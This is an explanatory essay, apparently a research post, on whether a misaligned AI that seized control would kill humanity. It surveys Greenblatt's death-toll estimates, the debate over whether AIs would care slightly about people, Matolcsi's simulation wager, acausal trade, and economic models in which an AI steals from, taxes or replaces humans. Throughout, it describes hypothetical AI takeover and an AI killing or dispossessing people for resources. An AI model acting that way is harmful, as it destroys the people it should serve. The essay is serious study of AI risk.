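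In reply to a similar objection, Greenblatt has said that by caring slightly he means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large those resources turn out to be. He accepts that an AI would not keep humans alive if it cared only about how the matter in the universe ended up. But he thinks people often care in the way he describes, since even fairly committed utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

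He seems right about people. But this makes slight care a more demanding condition than it sounds, because a preference for human survival could be strong enough to decide every choice on Earth and still be far too weak to outweigh three galaxies a year.

### When the AI is in a hurry

The cost of delay is tiny only for an AI that values the distant future about as much as the present. Suppose an AI values results 10 per cent less for each year it has to wait. After a month's delay, everything it hopes to achieve is worth this fraction of what it was worth before:

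0.9^(1/12) ≈ 0.991

The AI loses about 0.9 per cent, roughly 500 million times what a patient AI would lose. It would accept the delay only if it gave human survival a weight of nearly one in a hundred. With a weight of one in a thousand, it would wait about three and a half days. By the table's figures, that is long enough to upload people but not to shelter them.

Greenblatt suggests that very slight care may not be enough for an AI to spare humans if a month's delay would reduce the value of the resources to the AI by more than one part in a million. An AI that discounts the future by just 0.0012 per cent a year would reach that threshold without seeming impatient. However, he expects most impatient AIs to be less interested in taking over, because the resources would be worth much less to them by the time they succeeded, and more willing to make deals with humans.

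Greenblatt gives two more reasons why slight care might not be enough. Rival AIs could be racing to expand, and any AI that slowed down to protect people would then lose a substantial part of its share of the resources. Or an AI might care slightly but never get around to acting on it, as human organisations are bad at pursuing goals that take very few resources but have little to do with the rest of their work. He thinks this second case is plausible but unlikely, since an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at handling small priorities.

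### Why an AI might care slightly

Christiano made his main case that AIs might care slightly about humans in the comments on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. By kindness he means using some of one's resources to help existing weak agents get what they want. He thinks humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources this way. Humans are the only example we have of minds this capable, so he finds it odd to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind.

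He also expects AIs to have messy preferences, made up of many parts that training produced for different reasons. The more parts there are, the more likely that at least a trillionth of the total favours people. Such a small amount of kindness would hardly ever affect what the AI did, so training would do almost nothing to remove it.

AIs might also be more likely to be kind because they learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and because developers reward them for treating people well. Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that made us kind, including our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to understand one another. He thinks machine learning is very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano replies that having many independent causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, and that anyone could write a similar list for AIs.

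Christiano finds one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human values while our ancestors were not very intelligent, whereas developers will keep training AIs as the AIs become much smarter than people. If kindness were a serious handicap in that training, it would eventually disappear. But he doesn't think this matters much unless kindness really is such a handicap.

A single example can't support much confidence in either direction. The human record is also mixed. People spend far more than a millionth of their income on conservation but still drive species to extinction, often because saving them would cost more than anyone will pay. Christiano's argument works best against people who are nearly certain that an AI would not care at all, but it doesn't show that an AI would almost certainly care slightly.

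### Whether slight care would keep people as they are

Soares grants that if an AI used even a trillionth of its resources to satisfy people's preferences in precisely the right way, the people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thinks there are very many ways to care about weak agents, and that few of them would turn out well for humans.

Soares gives the example of someone offering to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish for $5. He says he might pay, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping the fish grow into wiser creatures that understood friendship, which the fish might not want. He thinks an AI with a small budget for people would similarly prefer to spend it on something close to humanity that it liked better. People keep horses they no longer need because they enjoy having them around, but he argues in *But why would the AI kill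 us?* that an AI would keep humans for this reason only if it enjoyed having them around more than anything it could build from the same material.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of their book's online supplement. Even people who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least give an anaesthetic to animals that parasites are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise keep an edited version that suited its other preferences. Or it might grant everyone's wishes until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might also count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, and they mostly expect AIs not to pick up preferences from every concept in their training data.

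Christiano thinks this makes ordinary decency sound much harder than it is. If people tried to help a weaker species and found that it hated their plan, most would try something else. They could avoid murdering the species without a complete theory of what it would want on reflection.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where this exchange took place, doubts that kindness would survive much reflection. He suspects he would eventually stop giving special consideration to the people alive in 2022 and would care as much about beings who could exist instead. Another commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* would spend a large part of his resources to end factory farming, but would not mind a future without chickens. An AI that felt this way about people might treat them well while they lived but make no effort to keep humanity going.

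Another objection is that if an AI picks up a trillionth of our kindness, it could also pick up a trillionth of our cruelty. Christiano agrees that an AI might want things for people that they would hate. But he points out that such an AI would not be indifferent, and he is disputing the claim that an AI would care so little either way that it would use people for their atoms.

Soares's examples are persuasive reasons not to expect a *good* future from an AI that cares slightly, but they are less persuasive as reasons to expect extinction, because people are still alive in several of them. During the discussion, Soares moved a little towards thinking that an AI might keep existing people and warp them rather than kill them. This is less comforting the more severe the changes are, and Greenblatt counts it as death if they turn someone into an extremely different person without their informed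 consent.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people alive would die, on average, and the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be about 25 per cent. He calls his work low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and every probability in his estimate is a personal judgement.

He begins with deaths from industrial expansion:

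1. The chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive is about 85 per cent. The motive could be care for people or payment from some outside party.
2. The chance that a small motive is not enough, because of impatience, a race or a failure to act on it, is about 20 per cent. This leaves a chance of 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70 per cent, that people have enough protection.
3. The chance of a much larger motive, with a weight above one in a thousand, is perhaps 30 per cent. This would overcome many of the problems in step 2, so he lowers the 20 per cent to 15. The chance of enough protection rises to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent.
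4. The AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which improves people's chances slightly more.

Greenblatt puts the remaining chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity at about 25 per cent, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. He then adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
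| AIs that actively want to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion has not caused extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. Treating the causes as independent would give about 22 per cent, a small difference for figures this rough. He estimates that about 35 per cent of people die in the other 75 per cent of cases. That adds 0.75 × 0.35, or about 26 per cent, and brings the expected death toll to about half of humanity.

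The first number, the 85 per cent chance of some motive to spare people, affects the result by far the most. The reader who imagined the AI that gains points for stars put it at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using that range and keeping Greenblatt's other steps raises the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25 per cent to about 90. Halving the 15 per cent chance that a motive is not enough would lower Greenblatt's estimate by only about six percentage points.

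Christiano also puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. His agreement with Greenblatt adds only a little support, because they rely on much the same reasoning and Greenblatt links to earlier discussions of it. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with both. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they accept that people could survive but call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, though they give no figure. They compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might still save him.

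Greenblatt's 85 per cent also depends heavily on trade with outside parties. He told one reader that he saw a roughly 50 per cent chance that an AI would itself be kind enough to want people alive, and that he considered trade more important. If we leave out trade and replace the 85 per cent with 50, his method gives about a 57 per cent chance that industrial expansion would kill most people.

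## Whether outside parties could pay an AI to spare humans

An AI that does not care about people might still keep them alive if someone else offered it something it wanted in return. The payer would have to be beyond the AI's reach, or the AI could seize the payment. The payer might be an alien civilisation the AI meets later, someone running a simulation the AI suspects it is in, or an agent too distant to ever communicate with the AI.

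Suppose sparing people costs the AI a share c of its attainable resources, and it sees a probability q of a reward worth a share r. Sparing them pays if:

q × r > c

A patient AI loses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources if it delays for a year. A reward of one ten-millionth of its resources would make up for that loss if the AI thought it had more than a 0.2 per cent chance of getting it. That is a small chance, but nobody has seen any of these outside parties, so the true probability could be far lower.

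### Selling people to aliens

If some aliens wanted humans to exist, an AI that met them could hand over people, or records of their brains, in return for matter or territory. The AI would not need to care about humans or reason in unusual ways to make this trade. Soares finds this plausible. Replying to Christiano under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he accepted that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them.

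The AI would have to wait a long time to be paid. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away, since some would already have conquered the Earth if such aliens were more common. Even if they and the AI both expanded at nearly the speed of light, they would not meet for 50 million years. An AI that discounted the future by 0.0012 per cent a year would value a payment that far off at essentially nothing.

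A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research argued that the aliens would also need an unusual kind of kindness, one that regrets the loss of humans in particular and that a trillion other happy beings could not satisfy. He put the chance that trade with aliens would give an AI a reason to spare people at 5 to 10 per cent.

### The simulation wager

Rolf Nelson suggested on a message board in 2007 that an AI might spare people in case it was in a simulation, and Bostrom discussed a similar idea in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". Matolcsi develops the idea into a detailed proposal. He imagines a future in which humans have built a superintelligence that shares their goals and have spread across much of the universe. Some of them use a little of their wealth to simulate civilisations that are about to build their first superintelligence. When an AI takes over one of these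 simulated worlds, the humans running the simulation watch what it does.

To earn a reward, the AI must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, leave people free on Earth, and change its own code so that it will not harm them for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, the simulators stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on.

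A young AI in the real world could not rule out that it was in one of these simulations. If it spares people, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated, so it should spare them if it thinks the chance of being simulated is above 1 in 11. It could later conquer the galaxy and become confident that its world was real, but by then it would have bound itself to leave people alone.

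A year's delay would put about three galaxies out of reach, so ten planets would not make up for it. Matolcsi accepts this and suggests offering up to about a ten-millionth of the universe instead. If everyone now alive received an equal share of the universe, 800 people could provide that amount by giving up their shares.

In a 2022 essay, Soares argued against several weaker plans of this kind. In one, the AI gives people half the universe, and they use part of that half to simulate and reward it. Soares pointed out that the AI would do better to keep everything, since people could not give back more than they received. In another, people create simulated copies of the AI and make them suffer if it doesn't cooperate. Soares replied that a sensible agent ignores threats, because giving in encourages more of them.

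Matolcsi agrees with both replies but thinks his own plan avoids the problems. In it, the payment comes from worlds where people kept control, and it is larger than what the AI gives up. He also doesn't regard the plan as a threat, since even an AI that refuses can have a server to run on.

Soares also saw no particular reason why simulators would reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi answers that humans' descendants are among the most likely to simulate this period of Earth's history, and that his own post is evidence that some people intend to offer the reward. This makes kindness a better guess than an arbitrary alternative about what simulators would reward, but it doesn't show that the simulations will ever exist.

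### Trade without contact

In acausal trade, two agents each do something for the other without exchanging messages or goods. Each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. For example, people in a world where AI went well might make some paperclips because they predict that a paperclip-making AI in another world would spare the humans there in return. Matolcsi considers his proposal basically the same trade, described in a way that is easier to think about.

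Whether an AI would take part in such a trade depends on its decision theory, the rule by which it chooses between actions. Philosophers often compare these rules using Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The contents are already fixed when you choose.

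Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, explain the two main theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that gives you the best range of likely outcomes. Causal decision theory does the same but holds fixed anything outside your control. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent takes one box, because people who do so usually find $1 million in it. A causal agent takes both, because the choice can't change what is already inside. For the same reason, a causal AI would not spare people in exchange for paperclips in a world it could never affect.

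Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares have proposed functional decision theory, which favours taking one box even when you can see the money in both. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review from 2018, argues that you should take both because that guarantees an extra $1,000, even though people who take one box usually end up richer.

A superintelligence might not adopt a decision theory that supports acausal trade. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents who use such theories won't necessarily acquire more resources, even if the theories maximise expected utility by their own standards. Competition might therefore not favour them.

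The simulation wager can, however, work on a causal agent, because if the AI is in a simulation, sparing people causes the simulators to reward it. But Greenblatt warns that a causal AI that takes simulations seriously might lose everything it has to other agents making similar offers. An AI might also dismiss the idea. Matolcsi notes that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never give up anything because of an argument about simulations.

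Greenblatt also argues that trade with distant agents may come too late to save many people. The AI gives up the most by sparing people during a takeover and soon afterwards, when it may not yet be able to predict those agents well enough to trade with them.

Christiano thinks arguments for this sort of cooperation are quite strong when sparing humans takes so few resources. He mentions evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent should help others who reason as it does because its own choice is evidence that they will help it too. Soares replied that this had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. Because sparing people takes so little, an AI would need to give the idea some weight but would not need to be convinced of it.

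### How common the payers must be

Humans who solve alignment can only reward an AI elsewhere if worlds like theirs are common enough. Suppose humans succeed in a fraction p of the relevant worlds and lose control in the rest. If the successful humans pay a share R of their resources, an AI that values every paperclip equally should accept when pR is greater than (1 − p)c, or:

R > c × (1 − p)/p

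The number of simulations does not appear in this formula. Running a thousand times as many simulations multiplies the AI's odds of being in one by a thousand, but the same budget then gives each simulated AI a thousandth as much. Soares and Greenblatt think the number is irrelevant for such an AI. Matolcsi agrees, but would run many simulations in case the AI reasons less consistently.

The table gives the payment needed to cover a year's delay.

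| Fraction of worlds where humans succeed | Share of their resources they must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 10 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in a million | 0.02% |
| 1 in a billion | 20% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 200%, so impossible |

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Soares suspects that humanity survives in only an extremely small fraction of the branches from here. Someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance may not know whether it survives in nearly all of them or almost none. If almost none, the survivors may be too rare to pay an AI to spare humans in the other branches. If survival depended on 75 lucky coin tosses, the fraction would be 2⁻⁷⁵, and Soares roughly estimates that survivors who paid everything they had would struggle to buy the others even one star.

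Matolcsi replies that the survivors could come from branches that separated 200 years ago, as long as their civilisation was similar enough to ours to make the same offer. He and Greenblatt also find 2⁻⁷⁵ hard to believe even for branches that separated a few decades ago, because chance quantum events affect which people are born. If Soares's work lowers the risk of catastrophe by even one part in 10 billion, then a small change before his birth changed that risk by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

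This is a good argument against such a small number, but by the table's figures even one in 10 billion would be too rare to compensate for a year's delay. Soares said he had meant 2⁻⁷⁵ as the threshold for buying a star, not as an estimate. He agreed that earlier branches have better odds, but said their inhabitants would have many more doomed civilisations to help and less reason to favour ours.

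Soares had also argued that rescuers would waste most of their payments on imagined civilisations that never existed. Matolcsi persuaded him otherwise by pointing out that rescuers could wait until a real alien species in their territory was about to launch a dangerous AI, then stay hidden and reward the AI if it spared its makers. Soares replied that the rescuers could just as well reveal themselves and buy the species openly, which would be ordinary trade with aliens. Matolcsi still thinks simulations are useful, because they could influence an AI that had found no friendly aliens within reach.

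### Better uses and rival offers

Anyone who could pay would also have other uses for the resources. Matolcsi concedes that a total utilitarian, who wants to maximize the sum of everyone's well-being, should reject his proposal to trade ten planets for the Earth, because the ten could hold far more happy people. He would pay anyway, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he needs only a small minority to agree with him.

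It is less certain that people would still want to pay after they had survived. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his wealth on comics. He ended with a looser promise to pay if no serious objection had emerged by then. An AI deciding whether to spare people would have to guess whether such promises would last for millions of years.

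Other parties might reward the AI for doing the opposite. If there is a probability q₂ of a reward r₂ for killing people, the condition for sparing them becomes:

q × r − q₂ × r₂ > c

The incentives to spare humans and to harm them cancel only if they are almost exactly equal. With a cost as low as 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, even a slight difference could decide whether humans are spared. Greenblatt mentions one possible reason to pay for harm, which is to use it as a threat, but thinks it unclear why anyone would care about doing this to a powerless group of humans. Some people clearly want humans to survive, so the balance probably favours sparing them.

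A commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested that an AI that had won could run its own simulations and reward its younger self with planets for ignoring humans. This shouldn't sway an AI that cares only about the total number of paperclips, because its older self would have turned those planets into paperclips anyway, whereas planets from humans would add to the total. But an AI that cares about its own survival might be persuaded, and Matolcsi admits he doesn't know how to reason about that case.

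### Whether a stored record counts as survival

The AI would presumably sell humans in whatever form was easiest to provide and acceptable to its buyers. If aliens would pay as much for a brain scan as for a living person, the AI could scan everyone, let them die, and expand without delay. Soares counts this as death, even if aliens later revive the people in a zoo. Under Greenblatt's definition of extinction, humans whom the AI recreates later also don't count as survivors unless they descend from people now living.

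Matolcsi tries to solve this by offering the AI ten planets for leaving people alive and free on Earth, but only two for killing them and running their uploads. He would pay those two only if the uploads had experiences like those of living people. The extra eight planets would not make up for even a day's delay, so he would have to offer much more for leaving people alive to stop a patient AI from choosing the uploads.

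Rescuers might not pay the AI at all. Soares suggests that they could run copies of the people who died themselves, which would not require giving the AI anything and might be no harder to arrange than a bargain. Someone who regards a copy as the same person could take comfort in this, but the copies would give the AI no reason to spare anyone on Earth.

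## Whether trade would protect humans

A superintelligence that is indifferent to humans might still keep them alive if their work were worth more to it than the resources they used. The usual reason for expecting this is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently.

### How a less productive party can gain from trade

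Yudkowsky explains the principle in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, then argues that it will not save anyone. He imagines two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Country | Hours without trade | What it makes with trade | Hours with trade |
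|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 26 | 60 buns and 15 hot dogs | 25 |
| Sylvania | 50 | 45 hot dogs | 45 |

Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, and both countries get what they want for less work. Freedonia is faster at making both, but it could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 buns in the time it takes to make one. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes, and both countries benefit from trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog.

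An AI could be in Freedonia's position. Suppose it is ten times better than people at mining zinc and a million times better at designing spacecraft. Any hour it spends mining is an hour it can't spend designing spacecraft, so it might do better to pay people to mine the zinc.

The argument from comparative advantage works only while the AI's time is scarce. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* predicts that scarce computing power will force machines to specialise, leaving people the work that needs judgement or physical presence. But a superintelligence could build more computers. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a 2024 reply to Yudkowsky, points out that the textbook theory doesn't allow for workers who can copy themselves. An AI would never pay a person more for a job than it would cost to have a machine do it, so people's pay would fall as machines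 got cheaper.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Bernard Arnault, the billionaire in his sunlight comparison. However much Arnault wants an Oreo, he won't pay you $77 for one, because he can buy Oreos elsewhere for much less.

Hiring people could even leave an AI worse off, since it would have to check their work and wait for them to finish. One commenter compares this to letting a toddler cook your dinner with $77 worth of ingredients, which the toddler might ruin even if the labor were free.

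### Upkeep and land

Comparative advantage implies that some trade would benefit both sides, but not that both could live on what they earned. The economist Anton Korinek told Pethokoukis (2022), in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, that once AIs could do all human work, people could still find something to do, but perhaps not for a living wage.

*Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on what the history of horses implies for human workers, compares a horse with a tractor. In a day, the horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, and the tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse's comparative advantage is in ploughing. If a farmer has three acres to plough, giving one of them to the horse frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if that hauling earns $1 and the horse costs $2 a day to keep, the farmer is better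 off without the horse. Yudkowsky says the textbook arithmetic obscures this because it assumes that everyone's labour remains available whatever happens to wages.

Trade is even less likely to protect people who live on land the AI could use. Suppose that a plot yields 100 units a year to an AI and 10 to the person who lives there, who needs all 10 to survive. The AI could gain 15 units a year by hiring that person. If it leaves the person on the plot, it gains at most 15 and gives up 100, so it takes the plot.

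The AI could then use some of the 100 units to feed and house the person. If this took 10 units, the AI would do it because the person's work is worth 15, but it would not if the work were worth only 5. So people keep their land only if their work is worth more than the land, and those who lose it stay alive only if their work is worth more than their upkeep.

Solar panels covering as much land as crops do now would generate about 350 terawatts, or about 44 kilowatts for each person the land feeds. That is enough to run a few dozen of today's AI chips continuously. People could keep their farmland through trade alone only if their work were worth more to the AI than what it could do with that electricity. Indoor farms would need less land, but they would also need power.

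Yudkowsky's historical example is the European arrival in the Americas. The people already living there could work and trade, but their labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees with his conclusion but describes his explanation as confusing. Comparative advantage implies that Europeans could have become richer by trading peacefully, but they might have become even richer by taking the land.

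The same essay explains why the principle can't rule out conquest. David Ricardo, the economist who made the principle famous, compared countries that trade with countries that keep to themselves. A country that would lose by trading doesn't trade. This assumes that each country owns itself and that the other will leave it alone if it refuses. If England could conquer Portugal, it would still gain by having the Portuguese make whatever they made most efficiently, but Ricardo's model would no longer imply that the Portuguese gained anything.

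### What happened to the horses

Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but farmers got rid of most of them. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) asked economists to identify where the theory goes wrong in this case. It goes wrong mainly because a horse's work came to be worth less than its upkeep, although this took a long time.

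For centuries, new technology had created more work for horses. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods. Railways nearly wiped out the coaches that competed with them directly. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 to one in three years. But horses still carried goods and passengers to and from the stations, and according to *Learning more from horse employment history*, the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

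The internal combustion engine was different because it eventually did nearly everything that horses did. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, found that the number of horses and mules fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958. The decline sped up, from 44 per cent over the first twenty years to 57 per cent in the eight years after 1950.

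Slaughter explains less of the decline in horses than Yudkowsky suggests when he writes of them going to glue factories. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered horses and mules for animal food, mostly dog and cat food, in numbers equal to 6 per cent of that year's fall in the horse and mule population. From 1948 to 1958, the average was about 40 per cent. Many farmers kept their old horses out of affection, and much of the decline presumably came from breeding fewer horses.

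Some farmers let animals they no longer needed die of old age, which is a gentler way for a population to shrink than slaughter. Something similar could happen to people who lost their economic value. But the animals were spared because the farmers were fond of them and had room for them. An AI that did not care about people would have no such reason to spare them, and if it wanted the land soon, it would not wait for them to die.

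Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's own time did not become similarly cheaper. In the comments, the essay's author concedes that this weakens the comparison with people, since AI might lower the cost of almost everything they need. Wages could then fall a long way without anyone starving. This point is fair for manufactured goods and medical care but weaker for food, because an AI competing for farmland would make food more expensive.

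The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok is more optimistic. Many people responded to his post *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* by asking about the horses, and he answered them in *What About The Horses?* (2025). He gives three reasons why people are unlike horses:

- People and AIs are imperfect substitutes for each other, whereas engines could replace horses completely.
- People can use new technology and equipment to become more productive, and horses can't.
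- People own the AIs, and will spend some of what the AIs earn on things that other people make.

These are decent reasons to expect wages to hold up while people remain in charge. The first is doubtful for a system far more capable than humans at nearly every task. After an AI takeover, the second depends on whether the AI lets people keep the equipment, and the third no longer applies.

### Why we don't trade with ants

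People who doubt that an AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that this comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, or carrying glue to a crack in a wall.

She estimates what it would cost to have ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day. That much sugar would cost around $3, so the ants might work for $5 a day. Meat ants can strip and carry off a 1.5-kilogram carcass in about three weeks, or 70 grams a day, and the crumbs dropped in a small cafeteria probably weigh less than that. A colony could therefore keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour.

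We can't make this bargain with ants, since we can't explain it to them and they may lack the memory to keep a promise. AIs and people can talk to each other. Grace also thinks the comparison with ants encourages people to picture trade as a swap of existing objects, which the stronger side could steal. A service such as cleaning a floor can't be stolen in this way, because it doesn't exist until the ants do the work.

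Even a creature with no useful skills can sometimes offer to get out of the way. If we could tell the ants in a kitchen that there was honey in the garden, they would get the honey and we wouldn't need to kill them. An AI might offer people something in exchange for leaving a building site. This could reduce the chance of removal harm, in which the AI kills people because they are obstacles.

A deal in which people agree to move out of the AI's way is worth no more to the AI than the effort of removing them by force, which would be very little for an AI with an overwhelming lead. The people would also need somewhere to go, and an AI that covered the Earth with industry would want that land too.

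Grace acknowledges that ants can do things people can't, whereas AIs will probably be able to do everything people do at some point. She expects people to have niche uses for a while after AIs become powerful, because AIs may still be unable to do some things people can. This seems right, and it suggests that trade would protect people best early on, while AIs still have those limits.

### Thompson's four bargains

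Grace shows that people might have something to sell, but an AI strong enough to rob them might prefer not to pay. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks when an AI would do better to rob people than to trade with them. He assumes that the AI gives no weight to people's welfare and wants what they have. In his example, it needs their zinc to make paperclips. He considers four situations, and people generally do worse in each than in the one before.

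If people can still punish the AI by fining it, cutting off its electricity or limiting its computing power, the threat of punishment protects them only if they would be willing to carry it out. Suppose the AI decides whether to trade or steal, and people then decide whether to punish theft. If they would lose 8 units from the theft and 2 from punishing it, they will punish it. The AI will expect this and trade, provided the punishment is harsh enough. If they would instead lose 12 units by punishing it, they will put up with the theft, and the AI will steal.

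In the second situation, the AI is too strong to punish, but other AIs just as strong are nearby. If the local AI steals everything, people move some of their zinc production to the territory of a rival that takes less. To keep that production, the local AI may "skim", taking only part of what people make. Thompson calls this a market for theft.

In the third case, people have nowhere to go because one AI dominates or all the AIs collude. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of why autocrats don't take everything. If the AI takes all their zinc this year, people have little reason to produce more next year. The AI may do better by taxing them and leaving them enough to make it worth producing more.

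Let S be what the AI gains in the year it steals everything, T what it gains each year from taxing, and s what it gains each year after a theft. The discount factor d is a number between 0 and 1, and a gain that comes a year later counts for d times as much. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − d) to the AI. Stealing is worth S + ds/(1 − d). The AI therefore taxes people if:

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left-hand side is the value today of the AI's drop in income after a theft, and the right-hand side is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of stealing. For example, if S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the AI taxes people if d is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. An AI that valued next year's zinc at half the value of this year's would therefore steal everything, while one that valued it at nine-tenths would tax. The same formula covers the rival AIs, with skimming in place of taxing.

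Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test easily because it has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. It might even limit its own power, for instance by fixing the tax rate in advance, to give people more reason to invest. He thinks that even if the AI enslaved people, its patience would lead it to feed and educate them so that they did more work. He also warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, in the hope of making them less ambitious, might produce AIs that steal.

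In the fourth and bleakest situation, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many other AIs have claims on the same people. It therefore has no future tax revenue to protect. But people move first, and they can produce just enough to live on. The AI can then steal what little there is, ignore people, or pay in advance for zinc they will make later.

In this model, the AI can pay people in advance for zinc that it receives later. E is the zinc's value to the AI minus the payment, and I is what the AI gets by ignoring people and doing something else. Because the zinc arrives later, the AI multiplies E by a discount factor β, and it pays if βE is at least I. If E = 5 and I = 4, it pays when β is at least 0.8. Otherwise it leaves people alone, and they remain poor. Thompson adapted the model from Peter Leeson's work on how people in precolonial west central Africa dealt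 with bandits.

He concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that is short-sighted and that people can neither punish nor escape. His models usefully correct the idea that power and bad goals are enough for disaster. But in all four, people make something that the AI wants and would get less of without them.

### If the AI can replace people

Thompson assumes that T is greater than s, so taxed people bring in more each year than robbed people do. Under the argument about resources, the AI could instead remove the people and use their land itself. The following test adds this option to his model and is not in his paper.

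Suppose the AI takes 10 units in the first year, as before, but then earns 5 a year by running its own machines on the land, so s rises from 1 to 5. The AI now taxes people only if 5d is at least 6, which requires a discount factor d of at least 1.2, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough to save them.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing people | Value of stealing and leaving them there | Value of stealing and replacing them |
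|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| 2/3 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 19 | 55 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 109 | 505 |

In the original model, a patient AI spared people because they were the best long-term use of their land. Once machines are a better use, patience no longer protects people and may make the AI more likely to replace them. Suppose the AI must spend 50 units at the start to install the machines. With a discount factor of 0.9, replacing people is worth 5 units, which is less than taxing them, so the AI taxes them. A more patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.99, gets 455 units from replacing people and 400 from taxing them, so it replaces them. The AI switches from taxing to replacing people at a discount factor of about 0.98.

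The other bargains fail for similar reasons. A rival AI would welcome refugees only if they produced more than its machines could in the same space. In the last situation, people bargain by refusing to make zinc, but an AI with its own mines wouldn't need theirs. Ignoring these people would also mean leaving them on land the AI could use.

Thompson answers that people would keep a comparative advantage in dull work, because the AI's computing power might be better used for interstellar engineering than for mining zinc. This could well be true for a few years, while robots were scarce and designing better ones took much of the AI's attention. But mining zinc does not require a superintelligence. Once the AI could mass-produce simple mining machines, it would compare the cost of a machine with the cost of a person, as farmers did with tractors and horses.

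The number 5 is an assumption, and with any number below 4, a patient enough AI would go back to taxing people. In the example of the plot, the land yields 100 to the AI and 10 to the person living there, which suggests the true figure could be far above what anyone could pay in tax.

### Pollution and bribes

Thompson also applies his models to pollution, a side effect that harms people. He treats it as a kind of theft because it makes their water, air or land less valuable without compensation. If people can punish the AI, they can punish it for polluting. Otherwise, the AI chooses between polluting a little and a lot. Heavy pollution would make people less productive, so a patient AI that taxed them would keep pollution at a level they could sustain.

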